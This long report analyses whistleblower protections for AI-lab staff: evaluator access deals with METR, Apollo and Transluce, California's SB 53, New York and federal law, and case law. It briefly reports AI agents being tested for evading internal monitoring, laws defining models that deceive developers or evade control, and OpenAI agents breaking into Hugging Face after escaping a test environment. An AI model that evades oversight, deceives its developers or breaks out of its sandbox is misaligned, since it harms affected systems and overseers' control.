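Employees can tell an evaluator things that are hard to find in documents, such as that a log is incomplete or that a widely cited test stopped working months ago. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But the people who can explain a model's weaknesses often also know how it was built, and a lab has a legitimate interest in controlling who learns that. Staff therefore need to know which evaluators they may talk to, what they must leave out and which channels they may use.

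Two weeks after OpenAI announced the firings, Anthropic introduced much more open terms for the AI evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, the risks of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six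 METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

Anthropic's staff can therefore assume that they may answer METR's questions unless the subject is excluded. Model architectures, which the company excluded because of the high risk of leaks, are a large exception. How much of a model's reasoning appears on its scratchpad depends partly on the architecture, so an Anthropic researcher who wanted to warn METR that a planned design would hide more of the reasoning might be unable to describe the design. Balesni could have had the same difficulty at Anthropic as at OpenAI, though he would have known in advance which subject to avoid.

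METR also cannot necessarily publish everything an employee tells it. Anthropic said in October that METR could publish without prior approval, but that the company could remove limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of architecture. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic has removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms apply only to METR, which has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

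Anthropic had wider powers over the first major report that followed, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew how much was missing, but had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

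During the dispute over the firings, OpenAI also let outsiders examine a sensitive system. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing whether AI agents could evade the company's internal monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. METR published its report on 22 October and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Redacting a report on security weaknesses can be justified, since a full description might help someone exploit those that remain. The redactions do not show what OpenAI's staff had been allowed to tell the two researchers.

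### The rules OpenAI has issued since

The main written rules that followed the dismissals appeared in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models, and published protocols for discussions with employees, publication and settling disputes. The new terms were clearly narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators on 12 September.

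Apollo had the most detailed rules on talking to OpenAI staff. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, Apollo had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved, and OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of Apollo's people will work within OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted on thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee has told Apollo, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

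The requirement for confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it can expose the employee who speaks. To ask OpenAI to confirm a fact, Apollo has to reveal what it has heard, and in a small team managers may be able to guess who said it. After the September phone checks, staff would have reason to consider that risk before speaking frankly.

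The non-profit Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It has some protection against being quietly overruled, because it will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes to that committee. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December.

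METR's new assessment covers a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed, but the two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Korbak says he used that Slack to communicate with Greenblatt during the summer investigation, so the new assessors may have fewer approved ways to reach staff than their predecessors.

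All three dismissed researchers said the structure set out in the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and they saw it as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already committed to much more. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

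The protocols partly meet the researchers' request for clear rules. Apollo's staff now know what to do when an OpenAI employee approaches them, and an employee on the approved list knows that the company permits the conversation. OpenAI has not published equivalent guidance for its employees on which messaging apps they may use, how to clear a document before sharing it, or what they may discuss with safety organisations that have no agreement with the company. Korbak and Balesni say they were fired over these matters.

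OpenAI's general whistleblowing policy does not fill the gap either, since its main text names only public authorities as outside recipients. OpenAI's summary of the policy includes California's attorney general among them. An OpenAI researcher who is not on Apollo's approved list therefore has clearer permission to take a safety concern to the attorney general, who is suing the company, than to the evaluators it has invited in.

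## State law in California and elsewhere: who is protected and how retaliation is proved

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most advanced AI models, may protect an AI researcher who reports a danger to the state's attorney general, even if her company has broken no law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers only some employees and does not protect disclosures to journalists. New York's general whistleblower law covers more people and smaller dangers, but it does not protect disclosures to the press either.

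### Who may report under SB 53, and what

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The list has probably grown since, because labs keep using more computing power.

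SB 53 gives its new protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
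- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Researchers who test models for catastrophic risks clearly qualify for protection. LawAI thinks a broad reading of the law could also include anyone who works on information security, since they help protect the model weights, but a court may have to decide.

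A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

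- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars. The definition also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activities. As LawAI points out, it does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it might do. OpenAI's agents did the kind of thing the definition describes when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But an employee warning of a repeat would still have needed reason to foresee harm on the scale the definition requires.

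A covered employee can also report a breach of SB 53's own safety rules, whatever the scale of the harm. Under those rules, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

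These rules help a researcher who discovers that her colleagues skipped a test of a model's biological-weapons risk. If the lab's published framework requires the test, skipping it now breaks the law, and she can report it without estimating how many people the model might kill. The lab can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it removes the test, she will have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model itself is dangerous.

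### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects an employee's reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over that employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list either, so conversations like the ones Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI fired them for would not qualify for protection, whatever they discussed. SB 53 also does not protect an evaluator's own staff who report something they saw at a lab. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts whether the term includes members of Congress.

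Within these limits, SB 53 bars a developer from making or enforcing any contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The public has no right to obtain the report through a records request, but the attorney general may share it with the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. LawAI found no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene if the company has broken no law.

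### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must send the employee who reported a monthly update on the investigation. OpenAI's own policy, by contrast, sets no time limit for handling safety concerns. Developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

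An employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI warns that someone who sincerely raises a poorly supported worry could lose both their anonymity and any claim under SB 53. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made an anonymous report, and that person may be easy to identify in a small safety team.

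An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they win, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. Before the trial, they can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that keeps them in their job. To get one, they need to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees out of reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal.

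California's own penalties for retaliation are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer makes false statements, does not report an incident or fails to follow its own safety framework, but that clause does not mention retaliation. According to LawAI, the fine for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000 under the general Labor Code. The employee's lawsuit is a greater risk to a company with revenue above $500 million.

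### How the final amendments narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments limited the new protection to covered employees and restricted what they could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by an expert panel, had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the amendments, and his office would not name the people involved.

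The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing a threat to transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage to qualify. That overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause. But LawAI also expects the threshold to deter people, since the harm from a new technology is hard to calculate and a warning of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

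Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and can report a skipped test even if it never leads to harm. The Public Press overstates the law's limits when it reports that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. It seems to have mistaken the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, for a list of what employees may report. The list determines which employees' jobs are covered.

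Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He said that if too many people had whistleblower protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. This is a reasonable argument against protecting leaks to the press. It is a weaker argument against protecting contractors who go to the attorney general, because the state can keep their reports confidential and SB 53 tells officials to consider trade secrets before passing them on. The stronger reason for caution is that a wider law would bring more weak reports, which take officials' time even if nobody publishes them.

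Luskin (2025) argues that the law's whistleblower provisions fall short, but still calls the law a step forward because it protects internal reporting and requires companies to tell employees about their rights.

### Labor Code section 1102.5

An engineer outside SB 53's covered group can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation, including SB 53's safety rules. But the engineer does not have SB 53's protection for warning of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

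An employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The law, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Can A California Whistleblower Disclose What Has Already Been Reported?* (2014), also forbids retaliation because an employer believes that someone "may disclose" information, so a company cannot avoid the law by firing a likely whistleblower first. The state's Supreme Court later held that a report is protected even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court*. This matters when a lab employee reports a problem that the whole team already knows about.

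The section does not cover contractors, whom labs often use to test models. Subdivision (g), in the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), also excludes an employer's action against a worker who breaches the confidentiality of trade secret information. A lab might invoke this exclusion against an engineer who sent the attorney general a model's design along with evidence of a violation. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exclusion, so an employee it covers appears safer in sending technical documents.

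*Cal. Labor Code § 232.5* comes closer to protecting a conversation with a reporter, because it forbids employers to punish staff for disclosing information about working conditions and does not limit who may receive it. A researcher might therefore be able to tell a newspaper that her team works through the night before each launch. But the section does not permit her to reveal proprietary information or trade secrets, so it would seldom cover an unpublished test result.

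### Messages on a personal phone

California also limits an employer's power to search for the source of a leak. Labor Code section 980 generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include email, text messages and instant messages. It also forbids them to ask for the password to a personal account or have the employee open the account in front of them.

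As an exception, an employer investigating misconduct may ask an employee to hand over personal messages that it reasonably believes are relevant, provided it uses them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A lab looking into a suspected leak could probably ask for an employee's Signal chats with the suspected recipient, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

A demand to unlock the whole phone and let a security officer browse it is harder to justify. Most of what is on the phone will be unrelated to the leak, and the exception refers to asking an employee to "divulge" relevant material, not to opening accounts in the employer's presence. The employer could reply that the exception begins with the words "Nothing in this section" and so limits every ban in the section. Section 980 forbids employers to fire someone for refusing an unlawful demand but not for refusing a lawful one,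 so the employee has to guess which kind it is before deciding whether to comply.

### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who disclose conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). The law sets no minimum number of victims, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. It also applies whether or not the disclosure was part of the employee's job, so a lab could not argue that a safety researcher's warning was unprotected because it was routine work.

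| | SB 53 (California) | Section 1102.5 (California) | Section 740 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former employees, and individual contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks | None | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Recipients outside the company | The attorney general and federal authorities | Government and law enforcement agencies, and public bodies holding an inquiry | Public bodies, including courts, agencies and members of Congress |
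| Journalists | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Duty to tell the employer first | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Employer's defence | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same | It acted on other grounds, with no higher standard of proof |

New York's Section 740 is clearer about contacts with legislators than California's law is. Blake Lemoine says he gave documents about religious discrimination at Google to a senator's office. Section 740 would clearly have allowed this if he had first given Google a reasonable chance to correct the problem. An employee can skip that step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

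A New York employee can also refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. If the employer retaliates, the employee has two years to sue and can win reinstatement, lost pay and, for a wilful violation, punitive damages. But if the claim had no basis in law or fact, the court can order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees. The RAISE Act should still help them indirectly, because any breach of its safety rules will be illegal, so they can report it under section 740, the existing whistleblower law. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, should have at least the same indirect effect. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report violations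 to the government, and since 2025 it has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### Proving why the employer acted

Until 2022, courts in California disagreed about what a dismissed whistleblower had to prove. Some used a three-step test that the US Supreme Court had devised for discrimination cases. The worker set out a basic case of retaliation, the employer gave a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the worker then had to prove that the reason was a pretext. This test worked poorly when an employer had mixed motives, since a worker could lose because the stated reason was also true.

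Wallen Lawson promoted PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He said that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to PPG's anonymous ethics line. He had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him after it decided that he had not met the goals of an improvement plan. He lost in court at first, because a federal judge ruled that he had too little evidence that PPG's stated reason was a pretext.

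In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court held that Lawson did not have to prove that the employer's stated reason for dismissing him was a pretext. The worker must show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for a legitimate reason unconnected with the report. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording as the rule the court applied.

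The worker still has to show that the employer meant to retaliate, but retaliation doesn't have to be the only or main reason for what the employer did. Employers can also win under this test. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes a later case in which a California appeals court did not let an employee's claim go to trial because Sacramento County had undisputed evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

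Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him over a security memo he sent to the board. If the memo was a protected disclosure, that would make it a contributing factor under the *Lawson* test, and OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the planning document alone. But he would first have had to show that the memo was protected. In 2024 section 1102.5 required him to have reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law, and weak security is not always illegal.

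### A report to the state and a document for a reporter

Suppose the researcher who discovered the skipped biological-weapons test works for a large frontier developer in California. Her job is to assess such risks, and the lab's published framework requires the test. On Monday she sends the log to the attorney general. On Wednesday she gives a reporter an internal launch plan that mentions the skipped test. The lab fires her a week later for leaking the plan.

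Her report to the attorney general is protected because she has reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke its framework and therefore the law. Giving the plan to the reporter is not protected, even though it concerns the same skipped test. If she sues, the outcome will depend on how much the report influenced the lab's decision.

If nobody at the lab knew or suspected that she had contacted the state, she will lose, because her report cannot have influenced the decision to fire her. But suppose a manager wrote to a colleague on Tuesday that she had gone to the attorney general and would have to leave. Because the employee had not yet spoken to the reporter, the message is strong evidence that her report to the attorney general contributed to the dismissal.

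The lab must then prove that it would have fired her anyway for giving the launch plan to the reporter. It would not have this defence if she had contacted only the state. If it has dismissed everyone else it caught giving such documents to reporters, including people who had never contacted the state, it has a good chance of winning. It will probably lose if it only warned the others, even though she broke her confidentiality agreement.

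Charles Erhart, a bank auditor in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank's main regulator. He also copied confidential files and emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, which he said was for safekeeping. The day after he sued the bank for retaliation, The New York Times reported on the lawsuit, and shares in the bank's parent company fell by 30%. The bank countersued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement (*Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc*, US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2017).

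According to JD Supra, the judge held that the agreement could not stop Erhart from reporting to federal regulators, and considered his alleged disclosure to the press separately. After a three-week trial, a jury found that the bank had retaliated against him. It rejected the bank's defence that it would have fired him anyway, and all six of the bank's claims against him. It awarded him $1.5 million, a third of it for defamation. The verdict does not give other employees a right to talk to the press, since a jury does not have to explain why it rejects a claim.

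The bank said it had fired Erhart for failing to return from medical leave. *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (S.D. Cal. 2023) recounts the evidence against that explanation. After opening his locked cabinets and finding a memo about suspected wrongdoing by its chief executive, the bank had first tried to fire him on the spot for missing a single morning. Its policy was to dismiss people after three days of unexplained absence. The judge upheld the verdict in September 2023, almost eight years after Erhart sued. He received nothing for lost pay because he had not given an estimate of it before the trial. An AI researcher with valuable shares could lose far more by failing to provide one.

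### The firing of Ryan Beiermeister

Outsiders have no comparable evidence about OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reports that she had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", which would allow sexual content and which Altman had announced the previous October. It also reports the explanation that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

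Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argued that almost no one could prove this dismissal was retaliation. If California law protected her objections, she would have a better chance than they suggest. She would have to show only that her objections contributed to the decision, and would not have to disprove the discrimination complaint. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the complaint alone.

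However, the law probably did not protect her objections. Sexual content in a chatbot does not fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would help her only if she had told managers or officials that she reasonably believed the plan would break a law, such as one protecting children. Otherwise, OpenAI could have fired her for opposing the product without breaking either law.

The order of events is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of retaliation. Someone whose job is to review product policy will often have objected to something shortly before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the investigators knew about the dismissed employee's objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against executives who had not opposed a product. Those facts would be in confidential personnel files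 that OpenAI could not publish without exposing the colleague, so outsiders would probably not see them even if the company had acted fairly.

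## United States federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Federal law protects most civilian government employees who warn the press of a serious danger, but it rarely protects employees of private companies who do the same. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for the AI industry. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill still pending in late 2026, would protect staff who warn the government about a dangerous model, but not those who warn the press.

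### Two Boeing auditors and an air marshal

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann worked at Boeing, auditing the computer controls behind its financial reports. They thought the audits were unsound and spoke to a reporter at The Seattle Post-Intelligencer, which published an article in July 2007 about weaknesses in Boeing's computer security. Boeing required staff to refer press enquiries to its communications department, and it fired both men that autumn for giving information to the newspaper.

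They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of securities rules, but only if they report to one of these recipients:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- a member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct.

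In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not protect the auditors. They had argued that it also covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to someone on the list, and that an article can bring a problem to the attention of officials. The judges rejected this reading because almost any public statement can reach an official eventually, which would leave the list with little purpose. The auditors lost because they had told a newspaper, regardless of whether they were right about Boeing.

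Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed marshals about a possible plot to hijack planes. Within days, it told them by text message that it was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. MacLean learned that the TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress criticised the plan after the story appeared, and the agency dropped it within a day. The TSA later discovered that he was the source and fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information.

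The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), and he got his job back that year. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covered him as a federal employee, protects "any disclosure" of information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, certain other abuses or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act does not limit who may receive ordinary information, so an employee may take it to a reporter.

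The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect the public disclosure of classified information or of anything whose disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The court ruled that "law" did not include an agency's regulations, and that no statute prohibited what he did. If regulations counted as law, an agency could remove the protection by writing its own secrecy rule.

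The two cases had different outcomes because Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to named recipients, while the Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" on certain subjects. The Ninth Circuit made this comparison and noted that Congress could have written Sarbanes-Oxley the same way.

One reason to treat companies differently from government agencies is that a newspaper story can destroy a trade secret a company has paid for. But this does not justify punishing someone who reveals only that a company skipped a safety test.

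If Congress gave AI workers the same wording that protected MacLean, a lab probably could not defeat a claim just by citing its confidentiality agreement, because a contract is not a statute. The lab could still argue that trade-secret law prohibited the disclosure. The court would then have to examine what the employee had revealed, which the court in the Boeing case did not have to do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

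### How serious and specific a danger must be

MacLean could point to a hijacking plot, particular flights and a period when those flights would have no marshals. Warnings about AI are often less specific. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" excludes trivial risks and general fears, but an employee does not have to show that a disaster is certain.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most Whistleblower Protection Act cases said that the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to patrol parks and roads safely. The risks in her case, such as traffic accidents, were less than catastrophic. She won her job back in 2011.

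Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal test is therefore much broader than California's SB 53, which protects a warning of danger only if the possible harm is catastrophic. They give the example of an employee who foresees that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. If an employee of a private company warned the government of this beforehand, current law might not protect them. Under the federal test, the employee could describe a particular model, a weakness in its test environment and the systems it might reach, without having to predict a catastrophe.

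The test is harder to meet for dangers that are distant or depend on several later events. Mikita Balesni publicly estimated that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. That would be the gravest possible harm, but his estimate did not identify a particular model or failure. His campaign to keep models' reasoning visible was more specific, but a hidden chain of thought does not injure anyone by itself. It makes other dangerous behaviour harder to notice, so he would have had to explain what a particular model might do unnoticed and why that was likely.

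### Other federal protections and their limits

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the whistleblower protection in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. Paul Somers, an executive at a property company, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. The court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but it has a shorter filing deadline and does not offer double back pay. An employee of a listed AI company who tells only a manager that the company is misleading investors therefore has a weaker claim than one who has also told the SEC.

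The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to communicate directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies. In 2023 it fined the privately held energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up financial rewards for whistleblowing. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule. The rule could help a researcher who tells the SEC that a lab lied to investors about safety tests, but it does not cover disclosures to journalists or about dangers unrelated to securities law.

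The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. An employee can also include a secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps the document from the public. Someone suing over retaliation can share the secret with their own lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal. The immunity covers disclosures made to officials "indirectly", but this would hardly help someone who went through a newspaper, because the disclosure must be in confidence. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reveals a secret to warn of a lawful danger may not have immunity even if they tell only a government official.

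The National Labor Relations Act comes closest to protecting private-sector employees who talk to the press. It gives them the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to reporters. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling for technicians whom a DirecTV contractor had fired after they complained on local television about a pay policy. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and employees can lose its protection by maliciously lying or by attacking the company's products in a way unrelated to their working conditions.

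A group of OpenAI researchers who told a newspaper that the company was pressing staff to unlock their personal phones would have a good claim under this act, provided none of them was a supervisor. A researcher who told the same newspaper that a model might help someone build a weapon would have a weak claim, because the warning is about public safety and the researcher is acting alone. A group could link safety to workload by complaining that launch deadlines leave them no time to test models properly. The act would probably protect their complaint about workload, but not the publication of a confidential test report.

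### The danger and security reports the bill would cover

Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, while California's whistleblower laws leave out contractors. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues present this coverage as an improvement in a later version.

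The bill applies to almost any business that pays people for work, not only to AI labs. A bank employee could use it to report that the bank's lending software breaks federal law. The definition of an AI system is very broad, though it excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. This breadth would help people harmed by AI outside the labs. Supporters of the bill mostly talk about AI developers, but its breadth also gives companies in other industries a reason to oppose it.

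Workers can report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology comparable to the most advanced available.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security.

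For either kind of problem, the worker needs only a reasonable belief that it exists. CITP describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter. A sincere employee with little evidence could fail to meet the bill's standard, as Blake Lemoine might have with his claim that LaMDA was sentient.

The security provision closely fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's weak security. He would not have had to show that weak security was illegal or that a theft would hurt anyone. OpenAI could have disputed whether the directors who received the memo were "working for" the company and had power to act on it, as the bill requires. But he had shared the memo with senior managers earlier, and that disclosure would have been easier to protect. The bill would not have protected him for sharing the planning document with outside researchers.

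The danger provision covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the existence of one, which makes it narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose a researcher discovers that a new model can help design a biological weapon and tells a senator that afternoon, before her managers know. The lab could argue that it had not failed to respond, because it had no chance to. She would have a much better claim if her managers had seen the result and launched the model anyway.

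The same wording affects a researcher who learns that colleagues skipped a biological-weapons test. Breaking a company policy, or a state law such as SB 53, is not a breach of federal law, so she would have to argue that the model was dangerous and that skipping the test was an inadequate response to that danger. She could do so if, for example, the previous model had come close to the lab's danger threshold and the new one was known to be better at biology. Without such evidence, SB 53 might protect her better, because it would not require any.

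### Whether the press is a recipient

Grassley's bill protects reports to the US Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects internal reports to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes has the power to deal with the problem, and it protects workers who help an official investigation. The word "federal" does not appear before "regulatory or law enforcement agency", so a report to California's attorney general would probably qualify.

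The bill's list of recipients does not include the press. A worker who sued under the bill after speaking to a reporter would have an even weaker argument than the Boeing auditors, because the bill protects "providing information" to the listed recipients but omits the words about causing information to reach them. The list also leaves out METR and other outside evaluators. If OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak for how he talked to METR, the bill would not have helped him unless he could show that his internal warnings also contributed to the decision.

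This is a defensible limit for technical secrets, since a member of Congress can read a document without publishing it. The list also lets an employee choose among many officials, so one indifferent agency cannot block a warning. But none of these officials has to act on the warning or tell the public. If they all ignored it, the employee would still have no federal protection for taking it to a newspaper.

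The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which could leave an employee who hands over technical documents unprotected. The trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, while the bill's term "AI violation" also covers dangers that are not illegal. A lab could therefore argue that an employee who gave a senator a secret model design to explain a lawful danger had misused a trade secret and lost the bill's protection. The employee could answer that trade-secret law does not forbid a confidential warning to a legislator. Congress could settle the question by extending the immunity to everything the bill allows workers to report.

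It is also unclear whether the bill protects reports that safety staff make as part of their jobs. It neither expressly protects nor excludes such reports, whereas New York's law expressly protects them.

### Remedies, deadlines and contracts

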